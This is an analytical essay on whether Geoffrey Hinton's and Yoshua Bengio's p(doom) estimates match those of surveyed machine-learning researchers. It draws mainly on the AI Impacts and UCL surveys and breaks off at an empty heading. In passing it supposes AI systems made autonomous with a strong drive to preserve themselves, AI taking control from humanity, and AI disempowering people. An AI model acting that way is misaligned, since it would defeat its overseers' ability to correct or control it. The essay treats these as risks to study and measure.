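# Whether Hinton's and Bengio's views on AI risk represent machine-learning researchers

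## What Hinton and Bengio have said, and which figures can be compared

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are computer scientists who shared the 2018 Turing Award, often called the Nobel Prize of computing, with Yann LeCun for their work on deep learning. Deep learning is the method of training many-layered networks of artificial neurons, and today's AI systems are built with it. Hinton split his time between Google and the University of Toronto for a decade. Bengio is a professor at the University of Montreal and the founder of the research institute Mila. In 2023 both began to warn publicly that AI could end humanity or take control from it. Hinton left Google so that he could discuss the dangers without his words reflecting on the company, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *The ‘Godfather of A.I.’ Now Warns of Its Dangers*. Bengio had thought superhuman AI was 20 to 100 years away, but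 after ChatGPT and GPT-4 he cut his estimate to 5 to 20 years.

There were reasons from the start to doubt that Hinton and Bengio spoke for their field, although they are two of the three people honoured for founding it. Fortune (2023) reported, in the week Hinton's departure became news, that the pioneers who were warning about AI did not agree on what the dangers were or how to prevent them. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio himself described "pronounced disagreements among top AI researchers", especially about existential risk. LeCun, the third laureate, thinks that people will stay in control of the machines they build.

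Asking whether Hinton and Bengio represent machine-learning researchers combines two questions, whether their estimates of the risk are unusually high and whether the field has moved toward their views. If the field's typical estimate had risen from 2% to 4%, for example, it would have moved toward theirs, but they would still be outliers. If it had been 15% all along, they would be typical even though the field hadn't moved. One survey is enough to compare their estimates with the field's, but change is harder to measure because it requires surveying comparable people at two dates with the same question.

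Most of the numbers in this debate are called p(doom), an informal term for a person's probability that AI leads to human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. The term has no agreed definition or time limit. Some people mean literal extinction, as Scribner (2026) notes in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. Comparing one person's number with a group's also requires a summary of the group's answers, such as the median or the mean. The median is the middle answer, while the mean is the average, which a few very high answers can pull up. If five researchers answer 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 80%, their median is 5% and their mean is 19.6%. An answer of 20% would be four times the median but almost equal to the mean.

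### The figures in order of date

In 2023 Hinton put the chance of catastrophic consequences for humanity at about 10%, according to *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. He attached no time limit to the estimate. In July 2023 Bengio told *Background Briefing*, a programme of the Australian broadcaster ABC, "I got around, like, 20 percent probability that it turns out catastrophic." The quotation appears, for example, in *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page by If Anyone Builds It that accompanies a book arguing for a halt to superhuman AI. Three years later, lists of p(doom) estimates still give 20% as Bengio's figure.

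Hinton has spoken far more often, and the event he estimates has changed between interviews. On BBC Radio 4 in December 2024, he gave a 10% to 20% chance of human extinction within 30 years. In April 2025 he told CBS that there was "sort of 10% to 20% chance that these things will take over", and called this a "wild guess", as Nolan (2025) reported in *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub*. The range is the same as in December, but the event is different and he set no deadline. An AI could take control and leave people alive, or people could use AI to make a virus that kills everyone, without any AI taking control. Neither event implies the other, so only coincidence or habit would give them the same probability.

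Two months later, Hinton again gave a figure for extinction, with no time limit. He told the podcaster Steven Bartlett that there was a "10 to 20% chance they'll wipe us out" and called the estimate "just gut", according to The Singju Post's transcript. Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* reports that in a session with the journalist Nicholas Thompson, he gave a 20% chance of catastrophic harm to humanity within 20 years and again called such numbers gut feelings.

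Hinton's statements in 2026 also vary. In August he gave CNN a figure of 10% to 20%, but said that anybody who estimates such probabilities is making a wild guess, as Scribner reported. In September he told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI wiping out humanity was "a not unreasonable estimate", according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026). The 10% figure came from a question by the presenter of *Newsnight* about a claim by Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from the AI company Anthropic, that AI had a more than 10% chance of killing everyone within ten years. In 凤凰网's fuller account of the exchange, *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026), Hinton said that 1% would be a silly answer and that nobody knows how to make a sound estimate. He also said that the period in which he expects the danger has shrunk from 30 to 50 years, to 10 to 20, and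 now to perhaps ten years or less.

Hinton's earlier estimate of a 10% to 20% chance over 30 years works out to about 3.5% to 7% per decade, if the risk is spread evenly. His later estimate of 10% in a single decade is higher than that, which suggests he became more worried between December 2024 and September 2026 even though his percentage did not rise.

The reading is uncertain, though, because he was agreeing to another person's figure in a live interview, and a month later he again gave 10% to 20% for extinction in the coming decades in *The Guardian*. That interview also contains his plainest account of what the numbers are for. Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, had complained that Hinton's figure had no basis in science or research. Hinton answered, as 凤凰网 reported, that he was not predicting anything and only wanted to convey that something extremely serious might really happen. He added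 that nobody would get into a car after hearing that it had a 10% chance of rolling over. *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that at the same time he joined some 400 scientists in calling for a global body to contain AI. *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming* (Kennedy, 2026) describes a November interview with Channel 4 News in which he was still warning of "alien beings" that could threaten mankind.

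If Hinton means the number as a warning that gives only the rough size of the risk, the difference between 10% and 15% matters little, but we can still ask whether other researchers would put the risk closer to 10% or to 0.1%.

### How far Bengio's inputs yield 20%

ABC reported two of the inputs to Bengio's 20% estimate: a 50% probability that AI reaches human-level capabilities within a decade, and a probability above 50% that AI itself, or the people using it, would then turn the technology against humanity at scale. Their product is more than 25%, so reaching 20% requires a further factor that lowers the result.

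A blog post of June 2023 suggests what that factor was. In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* Bengio invited experts to put probabilities on four statements:

- A: within ten years we will know how to build a superhuman AI system at a cost that a midsize company can afford.
- B: if so, someone will deliberately instruct such a system to do something catastrophic.
- C: if A is true, someone will instruct it in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned, for example with a strong drive to preserve itself.
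- D: even if A happens, and then B or C, existing defences will protect us from catastrophe.

The risk is then approximately

P(A) × [1 − (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C))] × (1 − P(D)).

The square bracket is the chance that at least one of B and C comes true, assuming they are independent. If B and C each have a probability of 30%, the bracket is 51%. ABC's "more than 50%" therefore does not imply that Bengio thinks either malice or accident is likely on its own. The only factor missing from the reported inputs is the last one, the chance that the defences fail.

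With 50% for A and barely more than 50% for misuse or misalignment, an answer of 20% implies that the defences fail about 80% of the time. If misuse or misalignment had a 70% chance, the implied failure rate would be 57%, and if it were certain, 40%. The reported inputs are therefore compatible with 20% only if Bengio gave existing defences a chance of working somewhere in the wide range from 20% to 60%. The post and the interview also don't match exactly, since statement A requires AI that is superhuman and affordable, while ABC's version requires only human-level capability.

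The 50% figure is consistent with what he was writing at the time. The post gives a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 20 years for the arrival of superhuman intelligence. If the uncertainty is symmetrical in ratios (half as long is as likely as twice as long), the median is ten years, so the chance of arrival within a decade is 50%.

The event that the 20% describes matters more for a comparison. Bengio's definition of catastrophe includes outcomes "in which human rights and democracy are severely hurt" as well as those in which a large fraction of humanity dies. His formula also assumes no relevant change in regulation, so it gives the risk on the present course, not an overall forecast. The ten-year limit applies only to the arrival of the technology, and the catastrophe can come later. If he used the same definitions in his answer to ABC, his 2023 probability of human extinction must have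 been lower than 20%, but the published inputs don't show by how much.

Bengio (2023) told the US Senate, in *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, that recent progress had led "many top AI researchers, including us three" (himself, Hinton and LeCun), to revise their estimates of when AI would reach human levels of broad competence. This is a claim that the field had changed its views on timing, which need not imply much about its views on danger. LeCun revised his estimate but still rejects the alarm.

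### Hinton's own estimate and the one he gives in public

In June 2024 Hinton took questions at METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities. He said he actually thinks the existential risk is "more than 50 percent". *If Anyone Builds It* also quotes this remark. Hinton explained that he does not usually say so because other people think the risk is lower, and that a plausible figure taking into account the opinions of everybody he knows is more like 10% to 20%.

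Forecasters distinguish an independent impression, which a person forms from the arguments alone, from an all-things-considered estimate, which also gives weight to the disagreement of other informed people. Adjusting for that disagreement is reasonable. But Hinton's public number includes this adjustment, so it is already partly an average of his peers' views, and comparing it with the field's views is to that extent circular.

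Suppose, for illustration, that Hinton's own estimate is 50% and the people he listens to average 5%. If he takes a simple weighted average of the two, a public figure of 10% gives his own estimate a weight of one ninth, and a public figure of 20% gives it one third, so other people's views get most of the weight in both cases. If his peers were more worried, his public figure would be higher even if his own reading of the evidence were the same. Finding that Hinton's 10% to 20% is fairly close to other researchers' estimates would therefore be weak evidence that he sees the matter as they do.

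The circularity is only partial, because "everybody he knows" is not a sample of machine-learning researchers. In the Bartlett interview, Hinton placed himself between LeCun and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who is confident that superhuman AI would kill everyone, and called both positions extreme. His acquaintances, who include Yudkowsky, may well be more worried than researchers who publish at a large AI conference.

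Hinton's figure of above 50% is the better one for judging whether his view is unusually high. But he gave no time limit, "existential threat" is a loose description, and he has repeated the lower range far more often. Survey answers are also hard to interpret, because a respondent may give an independent impression or may have already adjusted for what colleagues think, and we can't tell which from the answer alone.

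The research group AI Impacts, which runs the main surveys of the field, asks in one question about the combined risk of human extinction or permanent and severe disempowerment. None of the laureates' figures is for exactly that outcome. The table lists the figures and the obstacles to comparing each one.

| Mark | Who and when | Event | Time limit | Obstacle to comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
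| 10% | Hinton, 2023 | Catastrophic consequences for humanity | None | Vague event, possibly much wider than extinction |
| 10% | Hinton, September 2026 | Human extinction | Ten years | He was agreeing with another person's figure |
| 10% to 20% | Hinton, December 2024 | Human extinction | 30 years | Probably adjusted towards his peers already |
| 10% to 20% | Hinton, April 2025 | AI takes control | None | People might survive a takeover |
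| 20% | Bengio, July 2023 | Catastrophic outcome, probably including severe harm to rights and democracy | Ten years for the technology, none for the catastrophe | Probably assumes no new regulation |
| Above 50% | Hinton, June 2024 | "Existential threat" | None | His view before he allows for other people's, while survey answers may be of either kind |

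## Placing their estimates among those of surveyed researchers

The 10% to 20% that Hinton usually quotes is above the median of the answers AI researchers gave in 2023, but not rare. At most a quarter of them gave an answer as high as his own estimate of more than 50%. These answers are from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The 2022 and 2023 rounds are the most useful here because Hinton and Bengio began their warnings between the two.

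From June to August 2022, AI Impacts surveyed a random half of the researchers who had published the year before at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, and 738 took part. In October 2023 it invited researchers who had published in six venues: the same two, the conferences ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI, and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. About 15% of those contacted took part, or 2,778 people. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a preprint by Grace, Stewart and colleagues, reported the results in January 2024. A revised version by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, covering both rounds, appeared under the same title in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in October 2025. The preprint's acknowledgements list Bengio among the 2023 participants, but the published answers are anonymous.

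### Four questions about catastrophe

Every respondent was asked about the long-run impact of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents were told to assume that HLMI will exist at some point, then divided 100% among five outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

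Each respondent also got one of three questions about extinction, which AI Impacts assigned at random:

- The general question was about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" as a result of "future AI advances".
- The loss-of-control question had the same outcome but a narrower cause, "human inability to control future advanced AI systems".
- The 100-year question was the general one with the words "within the next 100 years" added.

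Because the assignment was random, differences between the three groups' answers should come from the wording or from chance, not from who was in each group. These are the results for 2023:

| Question | Respondents | Median | Mean | Share answering 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run impact, "extremely bad" | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| General | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Loss of control | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
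| 100-year | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

The shares in the last column must be for answers of "at least" 10%, although both versions of the paper also describe them in one place as "greater than" 10%. The difference matters because 10% is a natural round number to give and is also one of Hinton's figures. On the loss-of-control question, the middle answer was exactly 10%, and it would have been higher if 51% of respondents had answered more than 10%. AI Impacts also used "10% or more" in its own summary.

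AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods says that every respondent who finished the survey faced two of these four questions, and that the medians were similar on all of them. That is good evidence that the typical researcher's answer is around 5% rather than, say, 0.1%, but it doesn't make the answers precise. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, so extinction by that route can't be more probable than extinction from AI in general, yet its median was twice as high. A five-point gap between a laureate and the median researcher is no bigger than the one a change of wording produced.

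### Where 10%, 20% and more than 50% fall

On the general question, 53% of respondents gave less than 10%, so an answer of 10% is just above the middle. On the loss-of-control question, 10% is the median. On the 100-year question, 59% of answers were less than 10%, as were 62% of the answers on long-run impact.

Neither version of the paper gives the share of respondents who answered 20% or more, but the preprint has enough detail for an estimate. It reports the distance between the answers one quarter and three quarters of the way up the ranking, which is 19 points for the general question. The lower answer must be between 0% and the median of 5%, so the upper one must be between 19% and 24%. An answer of 20% is therefore close to where the top quarter begins. The result for the 100-year question is almost the same.

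On the loss-of-control question, the median answer was 10% and the middle half of answers spanned 29 percentage points, so the top quarter began between 29% and 39%. At least a quarter of those respondents were therefore clearly more pessimistic than Bengio, whose estimate is 20%. On the long-run impact question, one in ten respondents gave 25% or more, and an estimate of 20% is higher than those of at least 62% of respondents and at most about 90%.

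Hinton's figure of more than 50% is harder to place. The top quarter of answers begins below 40% on all three extinction questions, so at most a quarter of respondents gave more than 50% on each, and at most about a tenth did on the question about long-run impact. Some respondents certainly gave more than 50% on the general question, because the answers have a standard deviation of 23 points, and with the same quartiles and mean it could not have exceeded about 21 if every answer had been 50% or lower. Whether the share above 50% was 3% or 20% can't be determined from the published summaries. An exact count is possible because the anonymised answers are public and AI Impacts released its analysis code with a reanalysis in December 2024.

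These placements treat the laureates' figures as answers to the survey's questions, though neither laureate was answering them. This makes Hinton look more typical than he is. In December 2024 he estimated a 10% to 20% chance of extinction within 30 years. Anyone who gave less than 10% for extinction or disempowerment within 100 years would, if consistent, also give less than 10% for extinction alone within 30. So at least 59% of respondents to the 100-year question were below Hinton's range, and probably many more, since some who gave 10% or more will have been thinking of later decades or of outcomes that humanity survives. The 10% within ten years that he accepted in September 2026 is even more unusual compared with the 2023 responses.

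Bengio's 20% may cover more than the survey's worst outcome, because his idea of catastrophe includes severe harm to human rights and democracy, which a respondent might have put under "on balance bad". But the 20% also allows for a 50% chance that the technology doesn't arrive within ten years, while the long-run impact question assumes it arrives. Making the same assumption raises his figure to 20% ÷ 50% = 40%. If most of that 40% is for outcomes as bad as extinction, he belongs in the most pessimistic tenth of respondents on that question.

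### Median or mean

How Hinton compares with surveyed researchers depends on whether one uses the median or the mean. His usual range of 10–20% is two to four times the general question's median of 5%, but the mean of 16.2% falls in the upper half of that range. A journalist could accurately write either that Hinton is four times as worried as the typical AI researcher or that his view is about average.

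The mean is so much higher because of the most worried respondents. Half of those who answered the general question gave 5% or less, another 3% gave less than 10%, and another 22% gave at most 24%. Even if all of them had answered at the top of those ranges, they would contribute 2.5 + 0.3 + 5.3 = 8.1 points, about half the mean. The remaining quarter must account for the rest, so their average answer was at least 32%.

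The median is a better guide than the mean to whether the laureates are unusual, because it shows how many colleagues are on each side of them. The mean is the forecast you would get by pooling all the respondents with equal weight, which a policymaker might reasonably want. That pooled forecast is 16%, but more than half of the respondents gave less than 10%.

An estimate of more than 50% is far above the field's centre. It is ten times the median answer to the general question and three times the mean.

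### Whether the field moved

AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports that almost all of its questions were identical to those in the 2016 and 2022 surveys, so new wording can't explain most of the changes below.

| Measure | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median for "extremely bad" | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Mean for "extremely bad" | – | 14% | 9% |
| Share giving "extremely bad" 10% or more | – | 48% | 38% |
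| Mean, general question | – | 15.7% | 16.2% |
| Mean, loss-of-control question | – | 20.5% | 19.4% |
| Year by which HLMI has a 50% chance | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Share wanting more priority for AI safety research | 49% | 68% | 70% |

The typical estimate of the danger did not rise in the year Hinton and Bengio raised the alarm, and worry about long-run impact seems to have fallen. The drop from 48% to 38% is very unlikely to be chance, since sampling error with 559 respondents in 2022 and 2,704 in 2023 would rarely produce a gap of more than about 5 points. Grace and colleagues report that the average probability of extremely good outcomes fell as well, so respondents did not simply become more optimistic. They moved some of their probability from both extremes toward the middle.

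The questions that mention extinction directly show no such fall. Their medians stayed at 5% and 10%, and their means barely changed. But in 2022 only 149 people answered the general question and 162 the loss-of-control question, so each comparison is uncertain by around 4 points either way and could miss a real increase of two or three points. The figures do rule out a large shift toward Hinton's private estimate.

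The median may also be less steady than it appears. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* mentions a 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues of 524 NeurIPS and ICML authors, whose median answer to a similar question was 2%. With that survey included, the series could be read as 5%, 2%, 5%, 5%. Perhaps opinion dipped and recovered, but it seems more likely that two surveys of the same field can differ by a few points for reasons unrelated to opinion.

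Expectations about timing changed much more. The forecast for HLMI moved 13 years closer between 2022 and 2023, after moving by only one year in the previous six. This fits what Bengio told the Senate about top researchers' timelines, but the respondents still expected it later than he did. His range for superhuman AI, 5 to 20 years from 2023, ends in 2043, while their combined forecast gives HLMI a 50% chance by 2047. They were also much less sure than a single date suggests. When AI Impacts asked when all occupations would be automated, instead of all tasks, the forecast was 2116.

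The survey questions partly explain why researchers expected HLMI so much sooner without becoming more worried about it. The long-run impact question assumes that HLMI arrives, and the general and loss-of-control questions have no time limit, so an earlier date needn't change the answer to any of them. It could have changed answers to the 100-year question, but AI Impacts introduced that question only in 2023, so there are no earlier answers to compare.

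Most of the growth in support for safety research came before Hinton's and Bengio's warnings. The share of respondents who wanted society to prioritize this research more rose by 19 points between 2016 and the summer of 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and by only 2 points in the following year, which is within sampling error. Over the same period, the median probability of an "extremely good" outcome fell from 20% to 10%. Hinton and Bengio can't have caused these earlier changes, because the field had already become more cautious when they spoke out.

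Wanting more safety research is also a much weaker position than sharing Hinton's and Bengio's fears. AI Impacts defined safety research as any research aimed mainly at reducing the risks of AI, including work to make models easier to interpret. Respondents also considered an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that an advanced AI would carry out people's requests to the letter, even when they wouldn't want the result. In 2023, 54% called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, but respondents did not generally think it more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI.

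None of these comparisons can show individual researchers changing their minds, because AI Impacts drew separate samples in 2022 and 2023 instead of questioning the same people twice. Suppose that a fifth of the field went from 2% to 20% after hearing Hinton, and another fifth went from 20% to 2% after working with ChatGPT and finding it unimpressive. The median, the mean and the share above 10% would all stay the same, although 40% of researchers had changed their minds. New entrants can also shift the average when nobody already in the field has changed their mind. The addition of four venues matters less, since the NeurIPS and ICML authors in the 2023 sample gave answers very similar to everyone else's.

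### What respondents thought of other people's worries

In 2023 AI Impacts also asked 671 respondents how far people's concerns about future risks from AI come from misunderstandings of AI research. Of these, 11% said "almost entirely" and 44% said "to a large extent", a total of 55%, compared with 59% in 2022. Only 17% in each year said "not much" or "hardly at all".

This result fits least well with the idea that Hinton and Bengio speak for their colleagues, but it is compatible with a median risk of 5%. A researcher can believe both that AI has a 5% chance of ending in disaster and that most people who worry about AI misunderstand how it works. The question was about "people's concerns" in general, and Grace and colleagues suggest that respondents had the general public in mind. Few of them would say that Hinton and Bengio misunderstand AI research, so the 55% is better evidence of how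 researchers see public alarm than of how they see the two laureates.

Respondents were also divided on whether AI should slow down. AI Impacts asked in 2023 which rate of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35% chose a slower rate, 27% the current one and 38% a faster one.

### After 2023

There are signs that views have changed since then. In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. This question differed from the one behind the 35% figure in 2023, and a researcher might support halting the most advanced projects while still being happy with the general speed of progress. Comparing the two figures is suggestive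 at best, unless the samples were also similar.

The 2024 round of ESPAI would be a better test because it belongs to the same series. It had 1,580 respondents, and AI Impacts published the results in 2026 under the headline "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought", which suggests that the forecast dates for advanced AI moved earlier again. The announcement contains no probability of extinction or disempowerment, so the comparison of risk estimates has to stop at October 2023. All but one of Hinton's figures are more recent, and he accepted the 10% figure almost three years later, in September 2026. If researchers have become more worried in the meantime, he is less of an outlier today than the 2023 answers suggest.

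## Checking whether the surveys describe the field

Comparing Hinton and Bengio with the survey medians assumes that the researchers who answered resemble those who didn't. Only 17% of the people AI Impacts contacted took part in 2022, and 15% in 2023. If worried researchers were more likely to reply, the field's typical estimate is lower than 5%, and Hinton and Bengio are further from their colleagues than the published results suggest.

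### Who answered

A low response rate biases a survey only if the people who answer hold different views from those who don't, which is called non-response bias. AI Impacts considers a 15% response rate normal for a survey of this kind. It cites an analysis by Hamilton (2003) in which the median response rate of 199 surveys was 26%, and the expected rate for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people was about 10%.

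Unworried people could bias the results by starting the survey and leaving when they see what it is about. This can have had little effect in 2023, because 95% of those who answered at least one question finished the survey. AI Impacts worked out an extreme case in which the missing 5% were the least worried people, and the least worried 5% of the rest skipped the extinction question. The true median would then be the 45th percentile of the answers received, which is a 5% probability, the same as the reported median.

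The same defence doesn't work for the 2022 survey, which only 73% of participants finished. If the 27% who dropped out were the least worried, the true median would be at about the 32nd percentile of the finishers' answers, which could be well below 5%. But people abandon long surveys for many reasons, so the real effect was probably much smaller.

Missing answers could have distorted the comparison between 2022 and 2023. The share of respondents giving "extremely bad" outcomes at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%, but only 76% of participants in 2022 (559 of 738) answered that question, compared with 97% in 2023. If everyone who didn't answer in 2022 would have given less than 10%, the 2022 share would have been 36%, and there would have been no fall.

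Bias can also enter through people who never start the survey. AI Impacts tried to prevent this by writing individually to every author it could reach, about 20,000 people in 2023, and offering $50 for taking part. The invitation gave the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk. About 15% of those who looked at the questions left without answering any, but they could see at most three pages, and only the third mentions human extinction.

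Some researchers will have recognised the organisers and guessed what the survey was about. In 2022 AI Impacts varied the logo on its invitations. Some carried the logo of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group long worried about superhuman AI, while others had a different logo or none. The response rate before reminders was 8% to 9% for every version. AI Impacts admits this wasn't a careful experiment, but if the logo had strongly affected who responded, the rates would probably have differed more.

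At least one researcher, former Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence president Thomas Dietterich, read the survey's questions and declined to take part because of them, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*.

### Results by group

The best evidence against a large bias comes from respondents with little interest in the subject. AI Impacts asked respondents how much they had thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Among those who answered "very little" or "a little", which meant at most a few conversations, the median probability of extinction or disempowerment was 5%, the same as for all respondents. Those who had thought about it a lot gave similar or somewhat higher answers. Only 10.3% said the subject had been a particular interest of theirs, so AI safety specialists made up at most about a tenth of the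 sample.

So enthusiasts didn't produce the 5% median. A subtler bias is still possible, because among people who had barely thought about the subject, the more anxious ones may have been more willing to spend 15 minutes on a survey about the future of AI.

Differences between demographic groups are a smaller problem. Women took part at 66% of the average rate and expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad, but they were only about a tenth of the people invited. Researchers with undergraduate degrees from Asia took part at 84% of the average rate and gave higher probabilities of extinction or disempowerment, so their lower participation makes the field look slightly less worried than it is. The median probability was at least 5% among people educated in each of the United States, Europe and Asia, and in both industry and academia.

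AI Impacts' FAQ has no comparison by seniority. One would help show whether Hinton's and Bengio's views are closer to those of researchers of their own standing than to those of the recent PhD students who write many conference papers.

### How much bias it would take

Suppose that 40% of respondents put the risk at 10% or more, and that people with this view were three times as likely to answer as everyone else. To correct for this, divide 40 by three, which gives 13.3 people with this view for every 60 without it. The true share among everyone invited to take the survey would be 13.3 ÷ 73.3, or about 18%.

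For the median, suppose that 58% of respondents gave at least 5%. If researchers who would give at least 5% were 58 ÷ 42 ≈ 1.4 times as likely to respond as the rest, they make up exactly half the field. If the difference in response rates was any larger, the true median is below 5%.

The table applies the same calculation to other amounts of bias. "Worried" means giving at least 10% in the second column and at least 5% in the third.

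| How much likelier the worried were to answer | True share at 10% or more, if 40% observed | True share at 5% or more, if 58% observed |
|---|---|---|
| Equally likely | 40% | 58% |
| 1.4 times | 32% | 50% |
| 2 times | 25% | 41% |
| 3 times | 18% | 32% |

With an overall response rate of 15%, the ratio of 1.4 means that about 17.5% of worried researchers and 12.5% of the others answered. None of AI Impacts' checks could rule out a gap that small. The claim that the median researcher gives at least 5% is therefore fragile, and the true median could easily be 2% or 3%.

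The worried minority is much harder to attribute to response bias. If worried researchers were three times as likely to respond as the others, a third of them must have answered, compared with 11% of the others, even though the invitation didn't mention risk. Even with that bias, nearly one researcher in five, or thousands of people, would put the risk at 10% or more. Hinton's 10% would be unusual, higher than the estimates of about 82% of the field instead of 60%.

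AI Impacts has some evidence on how many non-respondents are objectors like Dietterich. In 2024 it gave non-respondents a link to explain why they hadn't taken part. Twelve used it, and two said they wanted, among other things, to prevent the consequences they expected from such research. AI Impacts took this to suggest that perhaps 10% of non-respondents stay away for such reasons, though it thinks the real share is smaller. At 10%, these objectors would make up 8.5% of the people contacted. If all of them would have given less than 5%, the true share at 5% or more would be 53% (58% × 0.915), so objectors alone wouldn't bring the median below 5%.

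### What a respondent means by 5%

Even a perfect sample would leave some doubt about what the answers mean. AI Impacts' extinction questions also cover disempowerment, and the published answers can't be split between the two. AI Impacts reports some evidence that literal extinction accounts for only a small part, since some respondents mentioned other catastrophes in their comments. Hinton's 10% to 20% estimate for AI wiping people out should therefore be compared with an unknown fraction of the 5%. His estimate of AI taking control is closer to what AI Impacts asked about, if he thinks a takeover would be permanent.

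The format of a question can affect the answers more than its subject does. Karger and colleagues (2023) showed one group of lay respondents the odds of some rare events, such as death by lightning (1 in 300,000), then asked them to give the risk of extinction in the same "1 in X" form. Their answers were nearly six orders of magnitude lower than those from the usual format. A drop of that size would turn 5% into about 1 in 20 million.

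AI Impacts doubts that its own respondents would change their answers so much, for several reasons:

- Someone who believes the risk is 0.0001% and wants to enter a whole number would naturally choose 0% or 1%, so it is hard to see where 5% would come from.
- Many respondents gave 10%, 50% or other high figures, and it would be strange if all of these stood for minuscule probabilities.
- Respondents who had thought most about the subject gave similar or higher answers, although they had had more time to compare AI with other rare dangers.
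- Only one study is known to have found the effect, and the low answers are not necessarily the more accurate ones. The lightning example may simply have pulled people toward tiny numbers.

The first argument is weaker than it looks, because the lay respondents could presumably also enter 0% or 1%. The third is better because it concerns AI researchers themselves.

AI Impacts' own wording experiments suggest that format also affects researchers' answers, though far less. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when high-level machine intelligence would have a 50% chance of being feasible, and others for the probability that it would be feasible by certain years. The first group's answers put the 50% point 17 years away, and the second group's put it 34 years away. This framing effect, a change in answers caused by a question's wording rather than its substance, doubled the forecast,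 much as asking about loss of control doubled the median risk. But AI Impacts has never asked researchers for a risk in the form "1 in X", so nobody knows how they would respond.

Estimates also depend on how fast people assume AI will develop, and AI Impacts' extinction questions don't specify a speed. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts thought a deadly global catastrophe related to AI was about five times as likely with rapid progress as with slow progress. Some of the disagreement between Hinton and the median researcher may therefore be about speed rather than how dangerous a given system would be.

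### Asking what worries researchers most

A survey from University College London (UCL) seems at first to contradict AI Impacts. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) analysed 4,260 responses from June and July 2024. Only 3% of researchers named existential risk when asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and 87% thought AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks. According to Tech Brew (2025), 54% saw more benefits than risks, 33% saw about as much of each, and 9% saw more risks.

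The UCL team sampled people who wrote AI preprints posted between January 2020 and February 2024. This population is broader than AI Impacts' because it includes people who apply AI in other sciences and social scientists who study AI. The team invited 99,516 randomly chosen authors and did not pay anyone to take part.

This survey has two reported response rates. O'Donovan and colleagues give 7.6%, which counts the 7,595 people who started it. AI Impacts gives 4%, which matches the 4,260 people whose answers the UCL team analysed after dropping unfinished surveys and those without a recorded "yes" on the consent form. AI Impacts' 15% response rate for its own survey counts everyone who answered anything, so it should be compared with the 7.6%. The rates that count only people who reached the end are 14% for AI Impacts and 5.3% for UCL. AI Impacts' survey has the higher response rate on either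 measure, and the UCL team also expects some self-selection in its sample.

O'Donovan and colleagues object more to AI Impacts' questions than to its sample. They argue that asking for a probability of extinction treats researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future, hides how uncertain and divided they are, and gives them no chance to describe the risks in their own terms. They also note that AI Impacts focuses on existential risk. AI Impacts agrees that the answers are unreliable as forecasts. But it replies that governments have to act on somebody's guesses, and that the answers disprove the common belief that nobody who works in AI is worried.

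The objection is strong against using the 5% to measure the danger. It matters less for deciding whether Hinton and Bengio are unusual, because that requires knowing only what researchers believe, even if they are wrong. But some researchers may have barely formed a belief before the survey asked for one. Someone who can't remember thinking about smarter-than-human machines will still give a number when asked, but won't hold it as firmly as Hinton holds his.

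The two surveys' results are compatible because researchers can see a risk of extinction and still worry most about something else. For example, a researcher who gives human extinction a 5% chance but is nearly certain that AI will spread misinformation could easily name misinformation, which is already happening, as their one worry. Researchers can also expect AI to do more good than harm and still fear a disaster. Grace and colleagues found that 68% of their 2023 respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, and that 48% of these optimists still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance, so about a third of all respondents held both views. In another survey, which O'Donovan and colleagues summarise, Bao and colleagues classed 41% of 2,352 AI scientists as ambivalent, meaning that they saw both high risks and high benefits.

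The 3% also looks less striking beside the other answers. The UCL team sorted the worries into 51 categories, and the most common, malicious use, accounted for only 10.6%. "Existential risk" accounted for 3.4%, and the separate categories "alignment and control" and "disempowerment" for 4.0% and 1.0%. Together these three come to at most 8.4%, about the same as misinformation (8.8%). The total may be lower because one answer could count in up to three categories. Some answers about malicious use may also concern catastrophes, and Bengio's formula explicitly includes those that people cause on purpose.

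Still, the UCL results set Hinton and Bengio apart from most researchers. Both have made catastrophic risk their main public cause, while more than nine in ten respondents named something else as their greatest worry. Tech Brew points out that the survey predates reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering.

### Other surveys and forecasts

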